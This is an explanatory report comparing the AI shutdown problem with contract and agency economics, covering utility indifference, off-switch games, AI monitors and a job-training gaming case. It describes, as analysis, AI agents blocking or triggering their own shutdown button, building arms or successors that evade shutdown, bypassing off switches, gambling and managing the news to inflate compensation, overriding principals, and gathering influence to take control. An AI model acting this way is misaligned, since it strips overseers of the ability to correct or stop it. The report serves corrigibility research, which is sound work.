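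The claim that compensation costs nothing also depends on developers being able to write the AI's preferences. If the AI has acquired goals of its own, they would have to pay it in something it values, such as computing time, and budget constraints and rents would apply again.

### The human holds the private information

In most of the economics described so far, the agent has private information that the principal must get it to reveal. In the shutdown problem, the programmers have the private information, which is their judgement that something is wrong, and they also control the shutdown button.

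Economists call a principal in this position an informed principal. This complicates the problem because the agent can learn from what the principal does. Imagine a mine owner who has seen a geological survey and offers a miner either a fixed wage or a large share of any gold. An owner who knows there is little gold will readily promise a large share of it, so that offer suggests there is little gold. When choosing terms, the owner therefore has to consider what they reveal to the miner.

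Shutdown only partly matches the informed-principal problem. Programmers write the AI's utility function before they find anything wrong, so the AI can learn of a problem only from the button press, not from the function. Under utility indifference it has little use for that information, because after a press it maximises U_S plus a constant, whatever it thinks the programmers' reasons were. The agent's inference about what the principal knows, which makes informed-principal problems hard to analyse, therefore does not affect what the AI does.

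Another difficulty is that an informed party in control may have interests of its own. Bergemann and colleagues study a weak AI monitor that can see how far a stronger AI's preferences depart from the human's. The human wants the strong AI's action to equal some number, θ. Suppose the strong AI prefers θ + 0.3, the monitor prefers θ + 0.1, and each party's loss is the squared distance between the action and what it wants. A monitor that can only approve or reject will approve, and the human loses 0.09. A monitor that can set the strong AI's rewards will steer it to θ + 0.1, and the human loses 0.01. But if the strong AI had wanted exactly θ, the human would have lost nothing with the approving monitor, while the reward-setting monitor would still have moved the action to θ + 0.1.

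The proposed remedy restricts the monitor to a prepared menu of reward schedules. If the monitor misreports its bias, the schedule gives the strong AI an incentive to take an extreme action, which the monitor dislikes more than it likes getting the outcome it prefers. The human then gets θ, provided that the monitor's bias stays below a known bound.

If the programmers take the monitor's place and the rest of society takes the human's, the question becomes what incentive the programmers have to press the shutdown button for the right reasons. Soares and colleagues do not ask this question. An economist could fairly say that the reversal of roles makes the problem unusual for mechanism design but still part of the field.

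### Who enforces the bargain

A contract also needs an enforcer. Myerson's investors can keep the manager's stake of 50 because a legal system enforces their contract. It is not obvious what would enforce a bargain with an AI that could overpower its principal.

The dispute over whether agency economics applies to such an AI began in 2019, when the alignment researcher Paul Christiano described a gradual catastrophe in which AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people want, and some of them gather influence until humans lose control. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, the economist Robin Hanson (2019) objected that this did not fit what economists knew about agents. He defined agency rents as the extra that agents earn when the principal and rival agents cannot see everything they know and do. Economists had found that many things increase these rents, including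 noisy outcomes, impatience, and agents who are hard to replace or who coordinate easily. They had not found that smarter agents are worse, other things equal. Their models usually assume perfectly rational agents and still produce modest losses. Hanson asked readers to imagine a twelve-year-old monarch hiring advisers, and doubted that the child would do worse with cleverer ones. He therefore placed the burden of argument on those who said that AI was different.

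Armstrong answered with real child monarchs in *And the AI would have got away with it too, if...* (2019), including Edward V of England, whose "protector" Richard III deposed him and probably had him killed, and a ten-year-old king of Ayutthaya, whose chief administrator removed him after 36 days. Armstrong argued that economists see modest losses because they study settings in which strong institutions punish agents who go too far. Hanson's conclusion therefore depends on institutions or rivals being able to restrain powerful AIs, which nobody had shown. One reader pointed out that a list of deposed children proves little unless child rulers were deposed more often than adult ones. That objection is right about the effect of a gap in ability, but it doesn't refute Armstrong's point about institutions.

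Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson examined the dispute at length in 2020, consulting several contract theorists and Christiano. They concluded that existing results tell us little either way. Their reasons were more specific than Armstrong's:

- Economists rarely model a principal who is less capable than the agent. An extensive search turned up two papers in which the principal was the less rational party.
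- The principal in these models almost always knows every action the agent could take. The AI accidents people worry about involve actions that nobody foresaw, so the models assume the danger away.
- Conclusions depend heavily on the details of each model and seldom carry over to a new setting.
- Rents measure what an agent extracts while doing its job. They do not count what it later does with the proceeds, such as buying a weapon.

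The last reason is also why Carlier and Davidson thought Hanson had misread the scenario. Christiano told them that the scenario needed only ordinary rents, which AIs would accumulate and later use to gain control. Carlier and Davidson accepted that most models assume enforceable contracts, but did not think this was where Hanson's argument failed. They noted that people might stop using AIs if they could not enforce agreements with them. One commenter thought they had reached this point too quickly. Another noted that they had not described how they searched the literature, which matters because much of their argument depends on their not having found certain papers.

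In the discussion that followed, Hanson disagreed, saying that critics can accuse any theory of resting on unproven assumptions and that anyone who thinks unforeseen actions matter should build a model that includes them. Carlier and Davidson had expected such a model to produce whatever its author put in. Hanson answered that the supply and demand model is also simple but still useful.

Some later work has tried to close the gap. In a comment under Hanson's post, Phelps and Ranson reported experiments from 2023 in which agents built on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both now old models, overrode their principal's objectives in a simple online shopping task. They argued that training cannot remove the underlying conflict, because many people with different values build and use the same model. Bergemann and colleagues come closer to what Hanson asked for by modelling a designer who does not know which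 actions the AI can carry out. But the designer has a complete list of conceivable actions and can rule out any of them by giving it a reward of minus infinity. Their model still leaves out actions that nobody thought of and AIs that ignore prohibitions.

The most useful remark in the exchange for utility indifference came from another of Carlier and Davidson's readers, who thought talk of contracts with AIs was best taken as a metaphor. This reader expected people to direct AIs by setting their motivations, which no court has to enforce. If f is in the agent's utility function, the agent applies it without supervision. If training has installed something else, no outside party can make the agent act as though f were there. The doubt about enforcement is therefore the same as the doubt about writing the agent's preferences.

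### Deferring without being paid

The off-switch game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues is the best evidence that shutdown need not be a matter of compensation, because the AI in it accepts shutdown without being compensated. In the game, a robot is considering an action worth U to a human. The robot wants whatever the human wants, but it does not know U. It can act at once, switch itself off for a payoff of 0, or wait and let the human decide. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg and colleagues, 2017) recasts this as a standard game of private information in which nature picks U and only the human sees it.

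Acting at once is worth E[U], the average of U over the robot's beliefs. If the robot waits, a rational human allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative, so waiting is worth the average of whichever is larger, U or 0. The value of deferring is the gap between waiting and the better of the other two options:

E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0).

This can never be negative. Since max(U, 0) is always at least as large as both U and 0, its average is at least as large as both E[U] and 0.

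Suppose the robot thinks that U is 100 with probability 0.8 and −50 with probability 0.2. Acting at once has an expected value of 80 − 10 = 70. Waiting has an expected value of 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 0 = 80, because the human will stop the harmful action. Deferring to the human therefore gains 10 by avoiding a loss of 50 a fifth of the time. With the probabilities reversed, acting has an expected value of −20, so the robot's best alternative to waiting is to switch itself off for 0. Waiting has an expected value of 20, so deferring gains 20. If the robot were certain of U, it would gain nothing by deferring to a rational human.

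The robot in the first case would give up as much as 10 to keep its off switch working, while an agent with a compensation term would give up nothing. In economic terms, the robot's incentive constraint has slack, whereas utility indifference makes the agent's constraint bind.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think the shutdown problem left out the source of this slack by in effect replacing the human's choice with a chance event. With the same numbers, suppose a random fault switches the robot off with probability 0.2, regardless of U. Waiting is then worth 0.8 × 70 = 56, and the robot would give up as much as 14 to disable the switch. This description is a little unfair to Soares and colleagues, whose agent can influence the programmers and so does not face a mere lottery. But their agent's U_N is fixed, and a button press never gives it reason to think U_N was wrong.

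None of this needs a transfer, so it fits mechanism design poorly, but the mathematics is not new. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call their reasoning "exactly analogous" to the theorem that free information never has negative value to a rational decision maker, with the human's verdict as the information.

The result depends on its assumptions. A robot that is sure what the human wants will defer only to a perfectly rational human, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues agree that a car driving a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) gives an exact threshold for one kind of error-prone human. If the robot's beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and β measures how error-prone the human is, the robot defers when |μ| ≤ σ²/(2β). A human with β = 5 would wrongly approve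 an action worth −5 about 27% of the time. If σ = 10, the robot defers to this human only when it expects the action to be worth between −10 and 10. Designers can widen this range by making the robot less certain, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot with more doubt than the evidence warrants is also less useful.

More seriously, the robot's incentive to obey depends on what it is uncertain about. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) constructed cases in which this incentive disappears because programmers make a mistake in the set of reward functions the robot considers. Soares and colleagues raised a similar worry in 2015 with an imagined agent that is told to maximise the "internal satisfaction" of all humans but is unsure what that involves. It would want to find out whether opiates or stimulants work better, but would still resist anyone who tried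 to stop it drugging people. Economists will recognise this as the earlier doubt about whether developers can write the preferences they intend.

Deference can also fail when there is more than one AI. Agrawal and colleagues imagine two countries whose AI systems detect the same cyber threat. If the other system is off, waiting for human approval is worth 5 to each and acting is worth 4. If the other system acts, waiting is worth 2 and acting is worth 3. Each would defer if it were alone, but both may act because each expects the other to. They then get 3 each, whereas they would have gotten 6 each if both had waited.

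In *The Oversight Game*, Overman and Bayati (2025) extend the model to repeated decisions in which asking for help has a cost. They prove that, under certain conditions, an AI that gains by acting more independently cannot make the human worse off by doing so. They do not expect these conditions to hold on their own. The designer is meant to create them by setting the interface's costs and penalties, which is effectively mechanism design.

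### When the AI knows things the human does not

The original game gives the human all the information. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) let each side know something the other does not, while keeping both sides' goals identical and the human rational. They find that the AI's best policy can then include bypassing the off switch.

Their example is an assistant with some code for deleting a user's files. Only the user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows whether the code is of the legacy or the modern type. All four combinations are equally likely. Not running the code is worth 0, and running it is worth the following to both parties:

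| User's system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always waits for permission, users on version 1.0 refuse because running the code would give an average payoff of −1, while users on version 2.0 agree because their average would be 2. The expected payoff is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The assistant can do better by running legacy code without asking and waiting only when the code is modern. Users keep the same rule, and the expected payoff rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. No policy does better, so an assistant that shares the user's goals perfectly will sometimes act without permission. Programmers could reward it for waiting every time, but both sides would then lose 0.75 on average.

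Full deference returns if the human knows everything relevant that the AI knows, or if the AI can report all of it. Garber and colleagues show that partial steps in that direction can make the AI defer less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the assistant always waits if the user knows only the first digit of the version number. If the user knows the whole number, the best policy is for the assistant to run one type of code without asking. The expected payoff rises from 1 to 4/3 because the user's better information allows a more profitable division of labour, which in this case involves less waiting. Letting the AI send one more message can also reduce deference, in some games from always deferring to almost never deferring.

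These findings weaken the claim that shutdown lies outside economics. Garber and colleagues' theorem that better information cannot lower the best joint payoff comes directly from work on games by Lehrer, Rosenberg and Shmaya (2010), and they model messages as cheap talk. Their model removes the conflict of interest that compensation is supposed to settle, but the players still have different information.

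## Whether full compensation makes the agent ignore the risk of shutdown

Under utility indifference, p and v_S cancel out, and the agent ranks its first actions by v_N alone. Soares and colleagues prove two theorems from this, and both count against their proposal. By 1985, scholars of law and economics had reached the same conclusions about people who expect full damages if the other party breaks a contract.

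### Two theorems about the compensated agent

Theorem 5 in *Corrigibility* shows that the compensated agent exhibits shutdown neglect. It chooses its first action exactly as if it pursued U_N and believed nobody would press the button. The agent may know that a press is likely, but it loses nothing from one, so it has no reason to plan for it.

By Theorem 6, the agent will not give up any v_N to stay stoppable. If one first action is better by ε according to v_N and another is better by δ according to v_S, the agent picks the one with the higher v_N, however small ε is and however large δ is.

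Soares and colleagues illustrate this with a construction project in which the agent writes the software for the heavy machinery and can make the machines halt safely after a press. Suppose this takes a little extra work, so that v_N is 100 with the halting feature and 101 without it. Suppose also that v_S is 10 with the feature and −1,000 without it, because machines that keep running are dangerous. The compensation term f is then 90 with the feature and 1,101 without it. After a press, the agent gets 10 + 90 = 100 if it included the feature and −1,000 + 1,101 = 101 if it did not. It therefore leaves the feature out, and would do so even if a press were almost certain. Increasing the penalty for runaway machinery in U_S would not change this, because f would increase by the same amount.

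Soares and colleagues attribute the problem to their own desiderata, because an agent that acts exactly like a U_N maximiser until someone presses the shutdown button cannot also sacrifice U_N to keep its successors stoppable. They don't want the agent to put preserving its shutdown behaviour above everything else either, since it might then waste valuable resources checking and rechecking that it could still shut down. They leave open how much it should be willing to give up.

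*Human Control* sets the condition that the AI lose nothing by being cautious, which in the terms of Theorem 6 means that ε must be zero. Without such conditions, the paper warns, the agent does not prepare for a shutdown instruction and may build subagents that ignore one. Some later statements of the shutdown problem do not cover this failure. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) puts the repair and preservation of safety measures outside its scope. It uses a definition from the philosopher Elliott Thornley that requires only that an agent shut down when the button is pressed and neither prevent nor cause a press, so an agent that builds unstoppable machinery could meet it.

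An agent can ignore the risk of shutdown even without compensation. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) gives the example of Q-learning, a standard training method that values each action on the assumption that the agent will act optimally from then on, so the agent in effect ignores the possibility that someone will change its behaviour later. The review credits Armstrong with showing that this kind of ignorance is, in a certain sense, equivalent to indifference.

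### The buyer who cannot lose

When a seller breaks a contract, courts usually award expectation damages, which leave the buyer as well off as if the seller had delivered. Buyers often spend money in advance that pays off only if the seller delivers, as a nightclub owner does by advertising a singer. Lawyers call this spending reliance. Shavell (1980), in *Damage Measures for Breach of Contract*, treated damage rules as a substitute for the detailed contract that the parties never wrote, and noted that expectation damages lead buyers to spend too much on reliance. Because the damages cover whatever the reliance would have earned, the buyer treats it as a safe investment.

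In an example from Shavell's (2003) *Economic Analysis of Contract Law*, a buyer has agreed to pay 70 for a product and can spend either 5 or 50 preparing for it. The product is worth 100 to the buyer after the smaller outlay and 150 after the larger. Delivery will cost the seller 20, 60 or 200, with probabilities of 30%, 50% and 20%, and the seller will pay damages instead if the cost is 200. The extra 45 of preparation therefore makes the product worth 50 more, but the product is delivered only 80% of the time, so the average benefit is 40. Together, the buyer and seller would gain 39 on average from the smaller outlay and 34 from the larger. But the buyer receives the extra 50 either through the product or as damages, so the buyer is certain to gain 100 − 70 − 5 = 25 from the smaller outlay or 150 − 70 − 50 = 30 from the larger, and therefore chooses the larger.

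The resemblance to Theorem 5 is more than a matter of spirit. Leitzel (1989), in *Reliance and Contract Breach*, defines expectation damages as the buyer's payoff if the seller performs minus the buyer's payoff if the seller breaches, with both payoffs depending on the level of reliance, r. Write these as x(perform, r) and x(breach, r), and let p stand for the chance of a breach. The buyer expects

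(1 − p) × x(perform, r) + p × [x(breach, r) + x(perform, r) − x(breach, r)] = x(perform, r).

This is the calculation that gave v_N(a1) for the compensated AI, with different letters.

| | Shutdown problem | Breach of contract |
|---|---|---|
| Choice made in advance | a1 | r |
| Value if things go ahead | v_N(a1) | x(perform, r) |
| Value if they do not | v_S(a1) | x(breach, r) |
| Payment | v_N(a1) − v_S(a1) | x(perform, r) − x(breach, r) |
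| What the compensated party maximises | v_N(a1) | x(perform, r) |

Robert Cooter's work on precautions also contains a counterpart to Theorem 6. His 1985 article, reprinted as *Unity in tort, contract, and property* (2010), counts relying less on a promise as a precaution against breach. Posner (1997), in *Contract Remedies*, explains the argument with a business that has rented warehouse space for a future date and could reserve space elsewhere in case the deal falls through. Suppose this precaution costs $10 and cuts the loss from a breach from $100 to $50. With full damages, a business that takes no precaution loses $100 and recovers $100. One that takes it spends $10, loses $50 and recovers $50, so it ends up $10 worse off. In the notation of Theorem 6, ε is 10 and δ is 40, because the precaution improves the outcome of a breach, before damages, from −100 to −60. With full damages, the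 business would skip the precaution even if δ were a million.

Posner remarks that taking too few precautions and relying too much are the same mistake seen from opposite directions. The two theorems are related in the same way, since both hold because v_S cancels out.

Economists also knew that the effect persists under some other assumptions. William Rogerson's *Efficient Reliance and Damage Measures for Breach of Contract* (1984) assumed that the parties could bargain after a breach and found that three common remedies all produced too much investment. A court order to deliver was the least harmful, followed by expectation damages and then damages that merely undo the contract.

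A seller who breaks a contract has to pay the damages, which discourages breach unless delivery would cost more than it is worth. Economists accept some overreliance in return for this benefit. The programmers give up nothing to provide the compensation term, so it doesn't discourage them from pressing the button in the same way. They accept the agent's neglect of the shutdown risk because the term also leaves the agent with no reason to interfere with the button.

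### Preparing for work that may never happen

An example shows how much the neglect can cost. Suppose an agent can spend r on preparation, which brings in 20√r if the agent continues and nothing if someone presses the button. Then v_N is 20√r − r, v_S is −r, and the compensation term is 20√r. The programmers bear the cost of the preparation whatever happens, so they want the agent to maximise

(1 − p) × 20√r − r.

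Setting the derivative to zero gives √r = 10(1 − p), so the best outlay is r = 100(1 − p)². The compensated agent maximises 20√r − r, so it spends 100 whatever p is.

| Chance of a press | Best r | Surplus at the best r | Compensated agent's r | Resulting surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25 | 25 | 100 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 64 | 64 | 100 | 60 |
| 0.01 | 98.01 | 98.01 | 100 | 98 |

The programmers lose 100p² because the agent ignores the risk of shutdown. The loss is 25 when the chance of a press is 50%, but only 0.01 when the chance is 1%. The agent expects 100 in every row.

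### Does anyone really overrely?

The last row of the table resembles an argument that Eisenberg and McDonnell (2002) make against the whole theory in *Expectation Damages and the Theory of Overreliance*. They accept the model but complain that other legal scholars had come to read "can happen" as "does happen". In one of their examples, a concert promoter can spend $50,000 on advertising to raise the takings from $170,000 to $225,000. The band charges $100,000, which just covers its costs, and has a 10% chance of cancelling. Full damages make the promoter advertise, which is a mistake, but it reduces the expected gain from the concert only from $63,000 to $62,500. Sellers who often break contracts attract few customers, so p and the resulting waste are usually small in practice.

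This defence works for ordinary preparation by an AI that its programmers rarely need to stop, but it fails for the machinery. With a press probability of 0.01, leaving out the halting feature gains 0.99 × 1 = 0.99 and loses 0.01 × 1,010 = 10.1. This kind of loss shrinks in proportion to p, not p², and δ has no upper limit. Programmers want a shutdown button mainly for rare but very harmful events, so a low press probability shouldn't reassure them much.

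Eisenberg and McDonnell also list cases in which a buyer cannot overrely. A buyer of wheat can replace it on the market. Food bought for a restaurant that fails to open on time may resell at cost. Some reliance is all or nothing. If a boat may not sail without ten life preservers, buying nine makes no sense as a hedge against late delivery. Only some of these conditions will hold for an AI. If a corrected version of the system can take over the old one's data and tools, the preparation keeps its value. In the extreme case where the programmers recover all of r after a press, v_S is 0 and spending 100 is right at any p. Machinery that won't stop differs from wheat or spare food because it does its damage when the button is pressed.

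Their other main argument is that courts don't compensate people fully. They estimate that the prospect of damages is seldom worth more than 70–80% of the perfect amount even before legal fees, and that a $200,000 claim might be worth about $50,000 after them. Eisenberg and McDonnell's 2003 version goes further and concludes that in practice people probably rely too little. An AI with a correctly installed compensation term doesn't have to pay a lawyer or persuade a judge, so it resembles the buyer in the economists' model much more closely than real buyers do.

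Programmers could imitate the courts and compensate the agent only partly. Suppose they give it 80% of f in the preparation example, with p at 0.5. The agent then spends 81 instead of 100, a modest improvement. But it gets 0.8 × 180 − 81 = 63 after a press and 180 − 81 = 99 without one, so it again has a reason to block the press.

### A payment fixed in advance

Economists have a better remedy than underpayment, which is to fix the damages so that they don't rise with the buyer's spending. Posner's warehouse customer will take the $10 precaution even if damages are fixed at $200, far above the actual loss, because −10 − 50 + 200 = 140 is more than −100 + 200 = 100. To give the seller the right incentives as well, the fixed sum should equal the damages a sensible buyer would have been owed. In Shavell's example that sum is 30, so the buyer expects 25 from spending 5 and 20 from spending 50.

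Courts do something close to this when they say they will protect only "reasonable" reliance. Leitzel shows that this standard has a consistent solution, even though it seems circular because a reasonable person relies as far as the courts will protect them. If a court announces that it will protect reliance up to the efficient level, that level is efficient given the announcement, and the buyer chooses it.

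In the preparation example with p at 0.5, the efficient outlay is 25 and the corresponding payment is 20√25 = 100. Suppose the programmers promise the agent exactly 100 after a press, whatever it has spent. It expects

0.5 × 20√r − r + 0.5 × 100,

which is highest at r = 25. With that outlay it gets 75 whether or not a press comes. If the agent cannot touch the button, the economists' remedy works perfectly.

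If the agent can control the button, the remedy fails in two ways. The agent can spend 100 and block the press, which yields 200 − 100 = 100. Or it can spend nothing and press the button itself, which also yields 100. Both payoffs are higher than 75. Leitzel's own formula pays full damages up to the efficient level of reliance and no more after that. It removes the incentive to press the button, because an agent that has spent nothing gets nothing, but it doesn't remove the incentive to block the press.

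Contract theorists rarely had to worry about this, since a buyer can't normally force a seller to deliver, but they did encounter a weaker version of it. If damages only undo the contract, the buyer is better off with delivery than with damages. The buyer then has a reason to spend more, because doing so raises the damages and makes a breach more expensive for the seller. In Leitzel's numerical example, the efficient amount to spend is 0.483, but buyers spend 0.5 under expectation damages and 0.589 when they have this extra reason to spend.

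Setting the payment also takes a lot of knowledge. Eisenberg and McDonnell reject the remedy for courts partly because a judge would have to work out how much the buyer should have spent and what profit would have followed. Programmers are in a worse position than judges, since they would have to know the best action to set the payment correctly, and they want an AI largely because they don't know it.

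### Why a payment after a press is not enough

A cleverer formula for the payment would not help. The following proof is derived from the definitions and is not a published theorem. Let g(a1) be any payment that the agent receives only after a press, and suppose that the agent can block or cause a press without losing utility. The bold action is the one with the highest v_N. The prudent action is the one that maximises (1 − p) × v_N + p × v_S. Suppose that the prudent action has a lower v_N than the bold one.

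1. The agent can take the bold action and block the press. It then gets the bold action's v_N, whatever g is.
2. To prefer the prudent action with the button left alone, it must expect at least as much from that.
3. The prudent action has a lower v_N than the bold one, so the agent can expect that much only if a press, after the prudent action, is worth more than v_N.
4. In that case, an agent that has taken the prudent action gains by causing a press.

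In the preparation example, the bold plan is worth 100. An agent that spends 25 on preparation gets 75 if the button isn't pressed, so at p = 0.5 it would need at least 125 after a press to match the bold plan. It would then press the button itself, because it would get more with a press than without one.

So if tampering carries no penalty, no compensation given only when the button is pressed can make an agent both prudent and indifferent to the button. If tampering carries a penalty of 25 or more, the fixed compensation of 100 is enough, because 100 − 25 is no better than 75. The proof supports what Soares and colleagues suspect at the end of their paper, that no simple combination of U_N and U_S in the form they had tried would meet all their desiderata. That form leaves U_N unchanged when the button is not pressed.

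### Charging the agent for its cover

Correcting both branches avoids the problem. Let q be the programmers' estimate of the chance of a press, fixed beforehand so that nothing the agent does can alter it. Design the corrections so that, with or without a press, the agent expects

(1 − q) × v_N(a1) + q × v_S(a1).

The two branches have equal value after every first action, so the agent gains nothing by shifting p. It also chooses the action that maximises this weighted average, which is the prudent action if q is right. This scheme, like the proof above, was derived for this report and does not appear in the published proposals discussed.

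The compensation is easier to understand as insurance against a press. Utility indifference gives the agent cover worth f(a1) with no premium. The two-branch scheme gives the same cover but deducts a premium of q × f(a1) whether or not a press comes. A first action that increases the agent's loss from a press also raises the premium, so the agent has a reason to avoid it. At q = 0.5, an agent that spends 25 on preparation has cover of 100 and a premium of 50. It gets 75 − 50 = 25 without a press and −25 + 100 − 50 = 25 with one. An agent that spends 100 has cover of 200 and a premium of 100, and gets 0 in both cases. Blocking the press changes neither result. Like f, the premium does not affect whether the agent shuts down afterwards.

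The agent will also give up some normal utility to keep its machinery stoppable. It includes the halting feature if (1 − q) × ε is less than q × δ. With δ at 1,010 and q at 0.01, it will give up about 10 units of normal utility for the feature, which requires only 1. This is one answer to how much an agent should give up to preserve shutdown. Soares and colleagues thought the refund that causes the neglect was "fairly central" to balancing the two branches. The balance survives here because the refund comes out of the agent's own utility, but the agent can no longer be required to act exactly like a U_N maximiser before a press.

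Most published proposals keep that requirement. Carey tests a naive version of indifference that compensates the AI for shutdown with the value it expects when it reaches the point where somebody could press the button. The AI may still gain by avoiding that point or by turning itself into an agent without a button. Carey suggests compensating it with the value it would expect if it avoided shutdown altogether, but this compensation still applies on only one branch. Hudson values each action as though the agent had refused the update, so the agent in the preparation example would spend 100. A separate extension deals with successors. According to Soares and colleagues, Armstrong's version of indifference preserves shutdown behaviour, but the agent then acts on false beliefs in other ways and takes bad gambles.

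*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) reports more success. Its agent has a separate penalty term and an incentive to protect the reward function that contains its shutdown behaviour, so it has a reason to build successors that also shut down. The paper says the agent meets six desiderata if three formal conditions hold, some physical safeguards are in place, and the environment doesn't neutralise the incentive. One of the six is that the agent acts like an ordinary U_N maximiser until the shutdown button is pressed, so it would presumably also spend 100 on preparation, without planning for the shutdown.

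### Where the two-branch scheme falls short

The programmers have to choose q, and they may get it wrong. In the preparation example, an error reduces the surplus by 100(p − q)². If they set q to 0.2 when the true chance is 0.5, the agent spends 64 and the surplus is 16, compared with a maximum of 25. Plain utility indifference sets q to 0, which gives a surplus of 0. Any positive estimate is therefore better than none, as long as it is less than twice the true chance.

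Contract theory has a precedent for relying on a stated probability. Richard Craswell proposed that sellers announce their own chance of breach and that buyers be entitled to rely on the announcement even if it is wrong. Eisenberg and McDonnell object that sellers seldom know this chance. Programmers may not know the chance of shutdown either, since they want the shutdown button for errors they haven't foreseen.

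q also has to stay fixed whatever the agent does. If q always equalled the true probability of a press, the agent could lower its premium by jamming the button, and its expected utility would be the same as with no correction at all. But some first actions will alarm the programmers and make a press more likely, and a good premium would reflect that. With q fixed, the premium is no higher for an action that makes a press likely than for one that does not, if f is the same for both.

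The scheme also depends more on the two utility functions. Under plain indifference the scale of U_S doesn't matter, because f cancels it. With a premium, the agent trades v_N against v_S, so the programmers must decide how many units of one are worth a unit of the other, even though they don't trust U_N. If a flawed U_N valued the time saved by omitting the halting feature at 20 instead of 1, the agent would omit it at q = 0.01 despite the premium. The protection is therefore weakest where U_N most exaggerates the value of cutting corners, which is one of the errors the button is meant to correct.

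Finally, v_N is an average over the cases in which the shutdown button is not pressed. An agent that can influence which cases those are can raise the average without achieving anything, and the premium does not prevent this.

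## Whether the agent can trigger or inflate its own compensation

Soares and colleagues use a coin toss to show how an agent can raise its own compensation by choosing which cases count towards v_N. Under U_N, heads is worth 10 to the agent and tails nothing. The agent first chooses either to watch the toss or to build a mechanical arm that presses the shutdown button if the coin lands tails.

An agent that only watches the coin expects a utility of 5. If it builds the arm, the arm presses the button only on tails, so v_N is 10. The compensation term raises the agent's utility after a press to 10 as well, so it gets 10 however the coin lands. The agent therefore builds the arm, and would give up almost 5 units of normal utility to do so, even though the arm doesn't affect the coin and only switches off a working system half the time.

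Soares and colleagues say that the agent "manages the news", a phrase the philosopher David Lewis used in 1981 to criticise evidential decision theory. That theory ranks actions by how welcome it would be to learn that one had taken them. The agent in the example acts as though a commitment to press the button after bad luck could prevent the bad luck. Yet the compensation term works as its designers intended. A press and no press are both worth 10, so the agent is indifferent to whether the button is pressed, though it still has a strong preference about which coin tosses the presses follow.

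### Claiming on bad luck and inflating the average

The agent would benefit from building the arm even if doing so didn't change the size of its compensation. Suppose the programmers fix the agent's total utility after a press at 5, the expected value of watching the toss. With the arm, the agent can press only on tails, so it gets 10 on heads and 5 on tails, an average of 7.5. This selective pressing gains it 2.5. The other 2.5 comes from recomputing the compensation, because the average then excludes tails.

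| | Heads | Tails | Agent expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watch the toss, no press | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Build the arm, utility after a press fixed at 5 | 10 | 5 | 7.5 |
| Build the arm, utility after a press recomputed | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The difference grows when the agent can bet on unlikely outcomes. Suppose a gamble yields 10,000 with a probability of one in a million and otherwise nothing, so that it is worth 0.01 on average. If the agent takes the gamble and arranges for a press when it loses, it expects about 5.01 with the fixed payment, which is less than it could get from the coin, but 10,000 with the recomputed payment. Soares and colleagues warn that such an agent could take wild gambles and have itself shut down in all but the best outcomes.

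Insurers call the problem with the fixed payment over-insurance. If an insurer pays 5,000 for any stolen car of a certain model, an owner whose car is worth less than that has a reason to leave the keys in it, while an owner whose car is worth more has a reason to buy a better lock. A fixed payment of 5 likewise over-insures the agent on tails and under-insures it on heads.

Under-insurance gives the agent a reason to resist some presses. If someone else had built an arm that presses the button on heads, the agent would expect 2.5 under the fixed payment and 0 under the recomputed one, but 5 if it dismantled the arm. Soares and colleagues point out that programmers can have the same effect as this arm. If they would shut the agent down after news it regards as very good, it has a reason to change how they react. If the agent cannot reach its button, it might also do damage after every disappointment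 to provoke a press.

### Trainees whose files stayed open

Economists have studied the inflated average in public services that receive money for good results. One of the best-documented cases is the US Job Training Partnership Act of 1982, under which the Department of Labor gave extra funds to local training centres that beat certain targets. The most important target was the share of trainees who had a job on the day the centre closed their file.

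An earlier programme had tried similar measures without attaching money to them, and had let centres decide when to close a file. Courty and Marschke (2003) report in *Making Government Accountable* that the Department found centres had kept some trainees' files open for two or three years after last contact. An unemployed trainee whose file stays open never enters the average, just as tails never enters v_N once the agent has built its arm. A centre that found work for half its trainees could in principle have reported a success rate of 100%, in the same way that the agent turns 5 into 10.

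The Department responded by requiring centres to close a file once a trainee had gone 90 days without training. In *An Empirical Investigation of Gaming Responses to Explicit Performance Incentives*, Courty and Marschke (2004) found that centres typically closed the files of employed trainees at once, closed others on the day the trainee started a job, and waited until the last day to close the rest. This timing raised the measured employment rate from 47.0% to 58.3%, according to Courty and Marschke's chapter in *The Performance of Performance Standards* (Heckman, Heinrich and colleagues, 2011).

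Centres also chose the year in which an unemployed trainee would count against them. Suppose the target is 64% and a centre has closed 100 files, 70 of them for people with jobs. It can close 9 more files for unemployed trainees and still pass, so it holds any others until the new year. A centre that will miss the target anyway closes them all. Courty and Marschke found both patterns.

Courty and Marschke conclude that the gaming diverted resources from training. The centres that gamed the most produced the smallest gains in trainees' earnings, and people who trained in June, the last month of the accounting year, also gained less. If the gaming had affected only the bookkeeping, the Department could have discounted the reported figures and lost little. The agent's arm is similarly wasteful, because it shuts down a system that the programmers had no reason to stop.

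The Department kept revising its measures. In 1990 it began to count jobs three months after a centre closed a trainee's file. Of eleven administrators who answered Courty and Marschke's questions on the change, nine said that staff began monitoring former trainees during those months. Some centres paid for childcare or clothing and pressed employers to keep people on, but all of them stopped when the three months were up. Courty and Marschke describe the history as trial and error, and think that designers far from the daily work cannot foresee every response. Programmers have less room for trial and error, because the agent would be gaming the same button they need to correct it.

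### Equal on average, unequal in each case

Bengt Holmström and Roger Myerson's 1983 distinction between the ex ante, interim and ex post stages explains the problem with the coin. When utility after a press is fixed at 5, the agent expects 5 before the toss with or without a press, so the constraint binds ex ante. The equality fails once the coin has landed, because the agent does better by 5 without a press on heads and by 5 with one on tails. The agent in the model cannot act between the toss and the press, but it can build an arm that acts then.

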